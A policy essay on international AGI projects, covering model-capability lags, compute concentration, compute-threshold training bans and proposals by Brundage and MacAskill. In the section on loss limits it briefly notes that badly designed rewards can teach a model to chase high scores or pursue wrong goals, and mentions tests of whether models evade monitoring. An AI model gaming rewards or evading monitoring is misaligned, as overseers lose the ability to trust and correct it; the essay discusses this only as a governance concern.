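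Whether open-weight models are gaining ground is less clear. AISI's estimate of their lag fell to 4 to 7 months, from 6 to 10 months for models from January to September 2025. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, divides the field into eras that each begin with a breakthrough, and finds that open models catch up with the first closed model of each era in half the time it took in the previous era. But closed developers may have built better models by the time an open model matches that first one. Epoch's estimate of the average lag rose from 3 months to 4, and in the comparison of 17 benchmarks, the gap has been growing since January 2025.

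Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser and campaigns for open models, is among those optimistic about open models. It used METR's measure, the length of task that a model completes half the time, and found that open models lag closed ones by 4.4 months. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports Mozilla's calculation that this length doubles every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. At those rates, open models would catch up in about 11 months. One curve fit is weak evidence for that forecast, especially since much of followers' success may depend on having a leader to learn from.

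Followers also may not match the latest jump on schedule. When AISI evaluated Anthropic's Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in April 2026, it saw some of the largest gains in hacking ability since its tests began. The 4-to-7-month lag compares GLM-5.2 with models from before that jump, and AISI warns that it doesn't predict when open-weight models will match Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

### The United States and China

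Many of the best open-weight models are Chinese, so the gap between open and closed models overlaps heavily with the gap between China and the United States. Epoch AI found that every model at the frontier of its index since 2023 was American, and that Chinese models trailed by an average of 7 months, with a range of 4 to 14 months.

Some people think this gap has now closed. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) concludes that the distance between the top American and Chinese models has "closed almost completely", though it also raises doubts about how reliable benchmarks are. In July, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that Moonshot's Kimi K3 had beaten Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at building the visible parts of websites. Kimi K3 was launched 7 days after OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 37 days after Anthropic's Fable 5. scaling01, who gives these dates in *Have Chinese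 AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, doubts that the benchmarks show what they appear to.

The doubts look justified. In a joint assessment, UK AISI and CAISI (2026) tested Kimi K3 and its American competitors on 41 real vulnerabilities in the software that runs web pages in Chrome. The most capable American models ran code of their choice in 20 cases on average, while Kimi K3 never did. On "The Last Ones", Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models and 11 for GLM-5.2. But it completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, which only four publicly released closed models had done before. Raschka's index, which covers more than hacking, puts Kimi K3 95 days behind when its weights were released.

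China leads in open-weight models, which anyone can download. On 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the frontier, while Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. In November 2025, CAISI had observed that a growing number of Chinese companies were reaching the forefront of AI development in China and of open-weight development worldwide. If one of them stopped work, the others would remain, so an agreement with a single leading Chinese company would not cover the country.

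### Models that stay inside the company

All of these lags are between public releases. An exclusive project would have to worry about the models each company has on its own servers, which can be much stronger than the ones it sells.

Anthropic's models in 2026 give an idea of how far a developer's internal models can be ahead of its public ones. On 26 March, Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic was already testing a model called Mythos, which the company described in a leaked draft announcement as "currently far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities". Anthropic at first judged the model too dangerous to release. The public got its first model of that class on 9 June, 75 days after the leak (Nolan, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*, 2026).

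In August, Anthropic disclosed another model, Model 2, which is more capable than Mythos 5, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic staff use it heavily for coding and other work, but that the company has no plan to release it. A benchmark that covers only public models would not include it.

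When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it also had a model that could perform at gold-medal level in the world's most prestigious mathematics competition but was still months from release. Acharya and Delaney use this example in *The Hidden AI Frontier* to argue that companies increasingly hold systems considerably more advanced than anything the public can use.

The public lag between two developers understates the real lag if the leader holds its models back for longer than the follower does. Suppose the leader keeps a model for 75 days before releasing it, and the follower releases its own immediately. If the public lag is 93 days, the real lag is 168. If both wait 75 days, the real lag is also 93 days. Axios reports that some American companies have slowed their releases because of security risks, while Chinese companies have kept releasing models. The real gap between the two countries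 is therefore probably larger than the public one. But Chinese companies also hold models back. In August, Z.ai gave only selected security partners access to GLM-5.3.

This correction matters most to a government that wants to know whether its project would be ahead. Public benchmarks can't show this, and companies have commercial reasons not to disclose what their best models can do, so someone would have to test the models inside the companies.

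### Who has the chips

Skill at building AI is spread more evenly than computing power. An October 2026 estimate in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, based on customs records and data on domestic production, puts 72% of the AI computing power delivered since 2022 in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. An older Epoch estimate, for May 2025, put about three quarters in the United States and 15% in China. The difference doesn't show that China's share is falling, because the older estimate adds up the performance of known chip clusters and the newer one tracks where chips were shipped.

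Smuggling makes the Chinese figure uncertain. Epoch's median estimate is that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100s, a standard AI chip, into China by the end of 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median would be about a third of China's total AI computing power. China can't easily make up the difference with domestic chips. Epoch expects Huawei, China's main chip designer, to produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. A large data centre in Inner Mongolia that runs on Huawei chips has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, in Tennessee.

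Ownership of AI computing power is also concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's total at the end of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024. A single manufacturer, TSMC in Taiwan, makes almost all of the leading chips, according to Stanford HAI.

The companies that train frontier models often don't own the chips they use. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of theirs from cloud companies. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had access to about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, or 10 to 15% of the world's working supply, and Anthropic probably had access to more than a million. Together with xAI and the AI laboratories of Google and Meta, they probably used less than half of the world's supply, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). A project that took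 over these five developers and their rented chips would therefore probably leave more than half of the world's AI computing power outside its control.

AI computing power may soon become more concentrated. OpenAI's has grown about fourfold a year, while the world's total tripled in 2025. In a deliberately simple illustration, Epoch supposes that OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20% of the total, and that their computing power keeps quadrupling each year while the total keeps tripling. Their share would reach 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five.

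Developers with fewer chips have stayed close to the frontier. Epoch estimates that OpenAI used about 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train GPT-5, a leading model released in August 2025. It estimates that Moonshot used 5.8 × 10²⁴, about a tenth as much, for Kimi K2.5, released less than six months later in January 2026. GPT-5 scored 150 on Epoch's index and Kimi K2.5 scored 148.2. xAI's Grok 4 took perhaps 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, more than 80 times as much as Kimi K2.5, and scored slightly lower than Kimi K2.5. The compute figures for the two American models are speculative, but the gaps would still be large if they were wrong by a factor of two or three. Better methods and copying from the leaders can both save compute, and these figures don't separate their effects.

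A developer also needs chips to run a finished model. Kimi K3 takes up about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla's set-up for serving it lists 64 or more AI chips. It could run on one machine with eight of Nvidia's newest chips, but serving many users would require several such machines. Very few of the people who can download the model have that much hardware. The best open-weight model scores about 63 on one index, while the best that fits on one server scores 52.6 and the best that fits on a single chip scores 40. These drops are larger than the gap between the best open and closed models.

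For a government or a mid-sized company, though, 64 chips is a small order, and others can rent access. AISI estimated that a long simulated attack cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, compared with $85 with Claude Opus 4.5. Epoch found in August 2025 that a small model running on a home computer could match the best models from a year or less before. Hardware is a much bigger obstacle for anyone who wants to train the next frontier model or run hundreds of thousands of copies at once, for instance to automate AI research.

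Knowledge of how to build a frontier model is widespread, while the computers needed to train one and run it on a large scale are concentrated in one country and a few companies. Governments could take control of most of those computers by dealing with a few owners, but they would find it much harder to stop the remaining developers from learning how to do more with the computers they have.

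## Banning frontier training outside the project

An exclusive project works only if its members can stop everyone else from training frontier models. Hausenloy and colleagues designed their Multinational AGI Consortium around a worldwide limit on training compute. William MacAskill has since proposed a narrower ban, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to halt the development of superintelligence, has proposed a much wider one.

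### How the Consortium would work

Exclusivity is one of the Consortium's four main features. The Consortium would also put safety ahead of speed. Its researchers would first try to build provably safe models as capable as GPT-4, OpenAI's best model in 2023, and would move on to stronger ones only if they succeeded. It would be very secure, with computers cut off from the internet and each researcher knowing only part of the work. Finally, it would be collective, so all member countries would share benefits such as medical discoveries, though only selected experts would work on the most advanced systems.

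The ban uses two compute thresholds. Above the lower one, the "Frontier Threshold", a developer would have to accept close monitoring, reporting and regular audits by its own government. Above the higher one, the "Horizon Threshold", training would be illegal by default. Hausenloy and colleagues suggest that governments prevent training runs of 10²⁴ FLOP or more. This was strict even in 2023. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or 21 times the limit, so the ban would have covered runs of a size that companies had already completed.

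Cloud companies would do much of the enforcement, under orders from member states to block any training run above the limit. Hausenloy and colleagues think this would need no new domestic monitoring, because cloud companies already track the size of training runs for ordinary business reasons. Their argument is more convincing for OpenAI and Anthropic, which rent most of their chips, than for Google and Meta, which own huge numbers of chips and would be reporting on themselves.

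To make the ban last, members would also keep a directory of AI chips. They would restrict exports of the chips, their designs and chipmaking equipment to non-members and to members that break the rules.

Hausenloy and colleagues leave aside whether governments would agree to this and what laws they would need. They imagine the United States and a few other countries with most of the advanced developers first imposing national moratoria, which could then become the basis for a treaty. In the United States, a moratorium is still only a bill. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to outlaw superintelligent AI permanently, while Dario Amodei considers even a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build such AI first. Andrea Miotti, one of the Consortium's three designers,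 now campaigns for a prohibition, and his June 2026 article in Persuasion argues for one without mentioning a joint project.

### How many models the limit would cover

Epoch AI's list of models, which ends around mid-2025, includes 33 that probably took at least 10²⁵ FLOP to train and 22 more that might have. The 33 come from 12 developers. Seven are American (OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI, Nvidia and Inflection), three are Chinese (ByteDance, Huawei and Z.ai), and the other two are Mistral in France and Aramco in Saudi Arabia.

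The number is far larger at a tenth of the Consortium's limit. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) reports that at least 324 models were probably above 10²³ FLOP by May 2025. The number above 10²⁴ must lie between 33 and 324, and was around a hundred if the count falls by a similar factor with each tenfold increase in compute.

| Limit (FLOP) | Models above it | Models that would have stayed legal |
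|---|---|---|
| 10²³ | At least 324 by May 2025 | Small models |
| 10²⁴ | Perhaps 100 by mid-2025 | OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b |
| 10²⁵ | 33 to 55 by mid-2025 | DeepSeek-R1, Kimi K2.5 |
| 10²⁶ | About 30 forecast by the start of 2027 | Most Claude models released in 2026 |

These counts are rough because many developers don't disclose their training compute. Epoch often has to infer it from benchmark scores, and when Epoch tested this method on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. A government enforcing a limit would need the developers' own records.

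Setting the limit higher would leave fewer companies to supervise, but it would also exempt some of the best models. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, which came close to the frontier in January 2026, would have been legal under a limit of 10²⁵ FLOP. According to IT之家, Anthropic's chief scientist disclosed in December that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and many took much less. A limit of 10²⁶ would therefore have allowed most of that year's models from one of the leading companies.

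Wherever the limit is set, the number of models above it will probably grow quickly. The first model above 10²⁶ in Epoch's data was xAI's Grok-3, in February 2025. Epoch expects more than 200 models above that threshold by the start of 2030, and *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts 103 to 306 models above 10²⁵ by the end of 2028. Both forecasts extrapolate past trends, and Anthropic's disclosure suggests that developers may be making more progress with smaller runs than such forecasts assume. That would make the forecast counts too high, but it would also make the ban less effective, because more progress would happen below the limit.

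### How quickly the limit loosens

If algorithmic efficiency rises by a factor of *g* each year, a capability that takes *C* FLOP now will take *C*/*g*ᵗ after *t* years. If efficiency triples each year, what took 10²⁴ FLOP in 2023 takes 10²⁴/27, or about 3.7 × 10²², in 2026. A legal run just below 10²⁴ FLOP in 2026 then achieves what would have taken 2.7 × 10²⁵ in 2023, slightly more than GPT-4 took. So within three years, anyone outside the Consortium could legally train the kind of model that the Consortium was supposed to start with under heavy guard.

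The traditional estimate is that the compute needed to reach a given performance falls about threefold each year. It comes from 231 language models released between 2012 and 2023, for which the compute needed halved every 8.4 months, or fell by a factor of 2.7 a year. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026), which pools several measurements, combines this figure with a similar one, a 3.2-fold yearly fall in the cost of running open-weight models at a fixed score on science questions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of 2 to 6.

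However, the older training estimates don't fully count improvements made after pretraining. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* includes them, and its best guess is a factor of about 10 a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50.

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives even higher figures. It takes the models that reached each level of capability with the least compute so far, and fits a line to estimate how fast that minimum fell between 2023 and 2025. The median across levels was a factor of 16 a year, and a weighted average was 60. It predicted a factor of about 20 for the following year, with a range of 2 to 200. One commenter on the forum version thought the estimate was too high but agreed that 3 was too low. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) uses a similar method and gets a median of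 about 10, with results from 2 to 400, and warns that the method is quite unreliable.

| Efficiency gain per year | Compute needed in 2026 for what took 10²⁴ FLOP in 2023 | Time until a run of 10²⁴ FLOP matches GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| 2.2 times | 9 × 10²² | 3.8 years |
| 3 times | 3.7 × 10²² | 2.8 years |
| 10 times | 10²¹ | 1.3 years |
| 20 times | 1.3 × 10²⁰ | 1 year |

The lowest rate in the table comes from work on how efficiency depends on the size of a training run. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares old and new methods in small experiments. Most of the measured progress came from two changes whose benefit grows with scale: the switch to the transformer (the network design behind modern language models) and a better balance between model size and the amount of data. Epoch calculates that this implies a gain of 2.2 times a year at 10²³ FLOP. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, a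 decade of progress might amount to only a factor of 20. If that is right, part of the measured gain comes from running old ideas on more chips, and a ban on larger runs would stop that part.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, also found slow progress at small scale. They trained models using the best public recipe and the best public dataset from different years between 2019 and 2025. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, better data made training 12 times as efficient and better models made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two effects multiply, efficiency grew by a factor of 44 over six years, or 1.9 per year. But these runs are 100,000 times smaller than the Consortium's limit, and companies have private methods and data that the experiment couldn't include.

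A successful ban would also erode more slowly because smaller developers would have less to copy. Much of their recent gain may come from copying the leaders, and under a ban the only leader would be a secretive project. Hausenloy and colleagues recognise that the project could leak. They want it to look for ways to get the same ability from smaller, safer models, and they warn that anyone who applied those methods to today's largest models could make them much more capable. If the methods leaked, outsiders could also do more while staying below the limit.

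Progress could instead be faster than the estimates suggest, since most of them use models from 2025 or earlier. Better methods may also explain part of the acceleration that Cotra and Denain found in OpenAI's pretraining loss. Tripling each year now looks like a cautious assumption. Even at the slowest rate in the table, it would become legal to train a model as capable as GPT-4 outside the project in less than four years.

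### Gains after pretraining

Training compute gives a regulator a weaker measure of a model's ability when much of that ability comes from reinforcement learning. IT之家 reports that the Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet models had almost the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index. Mowshowitz attributes almost all of OpenAI's progress between 2023 and late 2025 to post-training and reasoning. A rule that covered only the main training run would have missed most of this progress.

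A rule can also count the compute used for reinforcement learning. But cloud companies would then have to add up many separate jobs, possibly months apart and on different companies' chips, and work out which of them belong to the same model. Epoch treats a base model and the versions built on it as one model in its projections, partly because the versions are so hard to track. Limits on training also don't cover the improvement models can get after all training has ended, by reasoning for longer before they answer.

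One alternative to limiting compute is to limit pretraining loss. Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI proposes that developers agree not to go below a certain loss until they have reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. This would fix part of the problem with compute limits. More efficient pretraining lowers loss, so a loss limit would not loosen as pretraining methods improved. But developers would need a common way to measure loss, since they train and test on different text.

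Kaplan agrees that loss is an excellent research tool but thinks it makes a poor limit by itself. A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. He also worries that it would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, in which badly designed rewards can teach a model to chase high scores or pursue the wrong goals. To get a better picture of what a model can do, he would rather combine several measures, including capability tests on finished models, tests of whether they can evade monitoring, and outside auditors working inside the companies. But Hausenloy and colleagues think testing a model after training is too late.

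### Lowering the limit

Hausenloy and colleagues expected efficiency to improve, so they proposed lowering the threshold over time. If efficiency tripled each year, banning the same capabilities would require lowering the threshold from 10²⁴ FLOP in 2023 to 3.3 × 10²³ in 2024, 1.1 × 10²³ in 2025 and 3.7 × 10²² in 2026. By 2025, the ban would have covered nearly all of the at least 324 models that Epoch counted above 10²³ FLOP.

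Lowering the limit from 10²⁴ to 3.7 × 10²² FLOP would change who the ban affects. If an Nvidia H100 chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second during training, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes 1,000 chips about a month, while a run of 3.7 × 10²² takes 36 chips the same time. At 2025 prices, 1,000 chips cost about $31 million and 36 cost $1.1 million. In 2023, Hausenloy and colleagues cited an estimate that fewer than 100 organisations, and probably about 30, were able to assemble enough chips for a state-of-the-art model. Many universities and medium-sized companies could afford 36 chips. If efficiency improves tenfold a year, the limit in 2026 would have to be 10²¹ FLOP, which a single H100 could reach in a month.

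The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has also grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. If the limit falls by a factor of three each year, each quarter's new chips could perform about 7.5 times as many illegal runs as those sold a year earlier.

Regulators who only want to license large developers can raise the threshold as the field grows, which is one of the options Epoch suggests for coping with the growing number of models. An exclusive project can't do this, because each increase would make more capable models legal outside the project. Efficiency gains already have that effect even when the threshold stays the same.

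### A halt without a joint project

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out MIRI's draft agreement, which would also ban training above 10²⁴ FLOP but would not have an international body take over the banned work. Developers would need approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, and could do smaller runs freely. The United States and China would lead a coalition to halt progress towards superintelligence until it can be made safe, potentially for decades.

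The draft dates from November 2025, two years after the Consortium paper. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, the same limit of 10²⁴ FLOP allowed about nine times as much effective compute by then. It would still have banned repeating the training runs of some fairly modest models. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10²⁴.

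The coalition would find existing AI chips, track new ones and make it illegal to keep more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent, outside monitored facilities. On the same assumption about chip speed, 16 H100s would need about five years for a run of 10²⁴ FLOP, which gives a fairly comfortable margin at first. In 18 days, they could pass 10²² FLOP, the level that requires approval. If efficiency tripled each year, the coalition would have to cut the limit from 16 chips to 5 after one year, 2 after two years and less than one after three.

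Scher and colleagues therefore want to stop most of the efficiency gains themselves, by banning research that advances AI towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. They give three reasons:

- Steady progress would eventually make ordinary home computers dangerous, and they think it would be wrong to monitor those even if it were possible.
- Progress sometimes comes in jumps. By one estimate, the transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, which is about two years of normal progress.
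- Someone might find a different way to build AI that needs far fewer chips.

They dislike restricting research but think it is necessary. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute, so governments could interview researchers and protect whistleblowers. Inspectors would also check that the medium-sized runs use only approved methods. Patel and Han's results suggest that these checks would not be enough if the rules covered only algorithms, because better data accounted for most of the progress the two measured. Collecting and cleaning text is much harder to recognise as dangerous research than designing a new kind of network.

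The halt also has to begin before anyone trains an AI that could do much of AI research itself, which is what Scher and colleagues designed it to prevent. Once such a model exists, governments would need to control how people run it as well as how they train new ones, which would be more invasive. OpenAI already credits AI with meaningful contributions to the design of its latest models, so such a model may be close or may already exist.

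A joint project could still follow the halt. Scher and colleagues list a globally monitored development project as one possible condition for lifting it, along with a research field with a several-year record of solving alignment problems. Halting first avoids giving one institution a monopoly before anyone knows how to build safe superintelligence. But if someone cheats, the members have no project of their own that is ahead of the cheater's.

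### MacAskill's narrower ban

In Forethought's *International AI projects should promote differential AI development*, MacAskill argues for a much narrower ban. He objects that most proposals, including his own earlier ones, would forbid useful systems along with dangerous ones. He is most worried about AI that can do AI research, because it could set off an intelligence explosion. He would give the project a monopoly only on training runs that exceed a compute threshold and are meant to build AI that can meaningfully automate machine-learning research or chip design, or create other potentially catastrophic technologies such as engineered pathogens.

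Other companies could keep training large models for other purposes. Governments would use grants, prizes or promises to buy them to encourage some of these models, such as ones that forecast events, advise on policy or help countries find agreements that benefit both sides. MacAskill thinks companies would find this easier to accept than a complete ban. Countries outside the project would have less reason to race, because they could still get many advanced systems, and in some cases the members would be better off if a rival had them too. For example, an AI that is good at finding such agreements is more useful if both sides have one.

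He describes two ways to enforce the ban. One requires companies to get permission for every large training run. The other, which is less restrictive but riskier, allows large runs unless they produce a forbidden capability. He thinks so few companies could afford such runs that, under either approach, the project could audit models repeatedly during training or place its own supervisors inside the companies. The law would not need a perfect definition of the forbidden capabilities, just as fraud is illegal even though no law lists every kind.

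| Proposal | Training banned outside the project | Who builds frontier AI | Response to rising efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multinational AGI Consortium | Above 10²⁴ FLOP | The Consortium | Lower the limit |
| MIRI draft agreement | Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Nobody until the halt ends | Ban the research |
| MacAskill's narrower ban | Above a high threshold, if the purpose is dangerous | The project and, for other purposes, companies | None below the threshold |

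A commenter on the note doubted that anyone could draw a clear line around AI that does AI research. The doubt is reasonable, because the same kind of coding agent, an AI system that writes and tests software, helps both a bank's programmers and companies trying to automate AI research. OpenAI's researchers use these agents, and the value of that use at customer prices has been doubling about every month, according to Epoch's October 2026 data. A ban that covered coding agents would take away one of the companies' main products and weaken MacAskill's argument that they could still make large profits within the rules, while a ban that exempted them would allow much of what he wants to prevent.

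A developer may also train a model with abilities it did not intend. Pachocki writes that nobody could predict which abilities would appear at which level of pretraining loss. A company could train a general model in good faith and find that it is very good at AI research. Audits during training might catch this, but MacAskill acknowledges that others could train a permitted model further until it has forbidden abilities.

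The narrower ban covers only runs that meet both conditions, so it has the same problem with efficiency as the Consortium's. A company could deliberately build an AI researcher as long as it stayed below the compute threshold. MacAskill wants a high threshold so that the ban affects only a handful of companies, but a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP would exempt most of Anthropic's 2026 models, whatever their purpose.

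### Countries that refuse to join

All three bans would work less well if a large country stayed out. A ban without the United States would have little point, because it would leave out most of the world's AI computing power and all of the leading companies. The effect of China staying out is less clear, because it has several developers near the frontier but far fewer chips than the United States.

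Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts China 6 to 7 months behind, or 13 to 14 months behind if it couldn't follow the United States. Chinese developers learn from the leaders' models, use methods that the leaders have already proved, and buy cheaper versions of the same training material. They would have less to draw on if the project's members stopped releasing new models. The Consortium planned to wait for as long as it took to prove that the next step was safe, but if the project stopped at a dangerous stage, China might catch up in 6 to 14 months.

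A ban could also help a country that refuses to join it. Thousands of researchers in member countries would lose their frontier work, and that country's government could offer to hire them. Investors might move their money there.

Smaller countries would probably take longer. Scher and colleagues think that if both the United States and China stopped, the next developer would need perhaps a couple of years to catch up. Mistral and Aramco had trained models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP by mid-2025, so France and Saudi Arabia would matter. But neither country makes its own advanced AI chips, and both would be vulnerable to export controls.

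Members could first try to make joining attractive. Scher and colleagues suggest offering countries security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, and imposing sanctions and visa bans on those that still refuse. If these measures failed, members could take further steps to disrupt a dangerous project. Trade penalties would work best on governments that regard AI as one industry among many. Members would most need to stop a government that expected the first AGI to bring military dominance, but such a government would accept heavy economic losses to get it.

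Chips give the members more direct leverage. The supply depends on TSMC in Taiwan and, as Miotti points out, on ASML in the Netherlands, which alone makes the machines needed to produce the most advanced AI chips, and Nvidia in the United States, which designs most of them. An embargo by those three countries could badly damage a holdout's plans. The compute used for the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year. If efficiency also triples each year, a developer's effective compute grows 15-fold. If an embargo held the country's training compute constant, only the threefold efficiency gain would remain, and one year's progress would take about two and a half years. If efficiency rises tenfold a year instead, it would take 1.7 years.

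But an embargo that slows a country down at the frontier can still leave it with more than enough chips to break the ban. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch considers this consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. At the price Scher and colleagues give, $3 billion buys about 96,000 H100s. Fewer than 6,000 H100s could have completed Kimi K2.5's final training run, at 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, in a month, not counting experiments.

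An embargo becomes more damaging over time if the members' own project keeps advancing, because the holdout falls further behind. If the project pauses, the embargo gradually loses its effect, because the holdout keeps the chips it has while the number it needs to reach the level where the project stopped falls by a factor of three or more each year.

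## Bringing the existing companies into one project

A ban can stop the leading companies from training frontier models, but it doesn't give an international project their engineers, methods or chips. Without these resources, the project would start out behind the companies. Proposals for getting them range from a voluntary merger to compulsion by the US government. One proposal would combine only the most expensive part of the companies' work.

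### Brundage's gradual merger

Brundage wants a few companies and countries to start combining their frontier work in one civilian project that others would later join. The members would first secure their computers, then work out how to make AI safe, then build AI far beyond human ability, and finally spread the benefits around the world.

Security comes first because otherwise a thief could steal everything the members had pooled. Brundage thinks that no AI data centre is both large and secure, and that companies and governments would have to work together to build one. Some chips have a protected area that is much harder to steal from, but a full-sized frontier model didn't fit in it when Brundage wrote. No single company had enough bargaining power to make the chip designers change this, so Brundage wants governments to press them to do so.

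In the second step, the companies would test one another's models, run large-scale automated safety research and agree on a single set of rules for scaling up. In the third, they would pool their chips, engineers and trade secrets to build more capable AI. Brundage expects progress to speed up then, partly because companies often seem surprised by one another's results, which suggests that their secrets only partly overlap. The project would then apply its best models to global problems, give others limited remote access to them and distribute weaker versions more freely.

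The merger would grow through small matching contributions. One company might offer 1% of its computing power, a second would match it, the first would raise its offer to 3%, and so on. Members could also sign contracts that take effect only when enough others have signed, so no one has to commit first.

This method suits chips much better than secrets. A company that loses trust in the others can withdraw its chips, but it can't take back a training method it has shared. The contributions would also have to become large before the project could lead the field. If five equally large companies each gave 1% of their computing power, the project would have a twentieth of what one company has. It would have more than each member had left only when each had given more than a sixth. Until then it could do useful work on security and safety, but its members would still be racing each other to build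 the most advanced AI.

Brundage gives several reasons why companies might take part. Cooperation could save them from harsher regulation or nationalisation, governments could become big customers, and leading the project would bring prestige. Some executives might also think it was the right thing to do. The threat of regulation or nationalisation is probably the most persuasive reason, but only if governments seem ready to act. Brundage also leaves open which of the project's inventions the companies could sell, and investors would want to know that before agreeing.

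### MacAskill's "Intelsat for AGI"

MacAskill's January 2026 note for Forethought gives governments the leading role. The project's nine founding countries would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence as the "Five Eyes", and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are important to the chip supply chain. Taiwan would not be a founder, which MacAskill hopes would make China more likely to join later. In a footnote to Forethought's newsletter version of the note, *An international project to develop AGI*, he suggests that Taiwan could invest as "Chinese Taipei" and perhaps get cheaper shares in return for chip factories.

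The project would pay one or more AI companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, to develop its models, and it would own the results without taking over the companies. It would also fund training runs perhaps 3 or 10 times larger than anyone would otherwise carry out. MacAskill wants the project to be far enough ahead that it can slow down at dangerous moments, and he expects the larger runs to make companies want the work. He accepts that this would bring AGI sooner, but thinks the extra control would be worth it.

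The lead from larger runs might not last long. If a rival's effective compute keeps growing 15-fold a year, the rival would match a run 3 times larger than its own after about 5 months, and one 10 times larger after about 10 months. These figures may overstate the lead because they assume that capability depends only on effective compute, and Kimi K2.5 came close to GPT-5 with about a tenth of the training compute.

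Larger runs would also be extremely expensive. On current trends, MacAskill expects the largest run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade, so one three times larger would cost $3 trillion. Investors would pay in proportion to their shares, except that 10% of the shares would go free to countries that follow the project's rules. The United States would hold 52% of the shares. Even if the project sold all the remaining 38%, the United States would pay 58% of the cost, or about $1.7 trillion. MacAskill wants to start soon, while the project can still afford to outspend everyone else.

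Companies that didn't win a contract could stay in business. Under the draft treaty, they would need the project's approval only for training runs above 10²⁷ FLOP, and would have to accept checks that they weren't building AI that could automate much of AI research. The limit is twice Epoch's estimate of Grok 4's training compute, and most of Anthropic's 2026 models used less than a tenth of that limit. Companies could therefore continue much of their current work, at least at first, which makes the plan easier for them to accept but gives the project less of a monopoly.

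MacAskill thinks the United States might accept the plan because allies could offer money, researchers and a guaranteed supply of chips, and could threaten to withhold chipmaking machines or sell them to China. He admits that many of these threats seem unlikely now, but thinks they would become more plausible if governments expected an intelligence explosion. Since first writing the note, he has become more hesitant about the whole idea, and now gives more weight to the possibilities that AI software will improve less explosively without extra chips and that ordinary commercial incentives will solve alignment.

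### How the votes would work

The number of votes would depend on the number of shares:

| Shareholder | Share of equity | Can it vote? |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 52% | Yes |
| The other eight founders together | 15% | Yes |
| Countries in good standing | 10% | Unclear |
| Later buyers | 23% | Countries can; companies and individuals can't |

Countries in good standing are those that follow the project's limits on training and don't attack its members. The note says that votes follow equity and that only countries can vote, which suggests that these countries could vote too. But the draft treaty in the note's appendix lists influence over decisions as a benefit that only members get.

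Most decisions need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions need two thirds of the votes and, according to the main text, the agreement of two thirds of the founders (six of nine). These include which company gets the contract, what values and limits the developers give the AI, when to release a model or its weights, whom to exclude and whether to amend the treaty. The United States could block any of these decisions, because everyone else together has at most 48% of the votes.

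Whether the United States needs anyone else's votes to reach two thirds depends on who counts in the total:

| Who can vote | Total votes | US share | Extra votes the US needs for two thirds |
|---|---|---|---|
| All shareholders, if countries buy the whole 23% | 100 | 52% | 14.7 |
| Founders and later buyers, if countries buy the whole 23% | 90 | 57.8% | 8 |
| Founders and countries in good standing | 77 | 67.5% | None |
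| Founders only | 67 | 77.6% | None |

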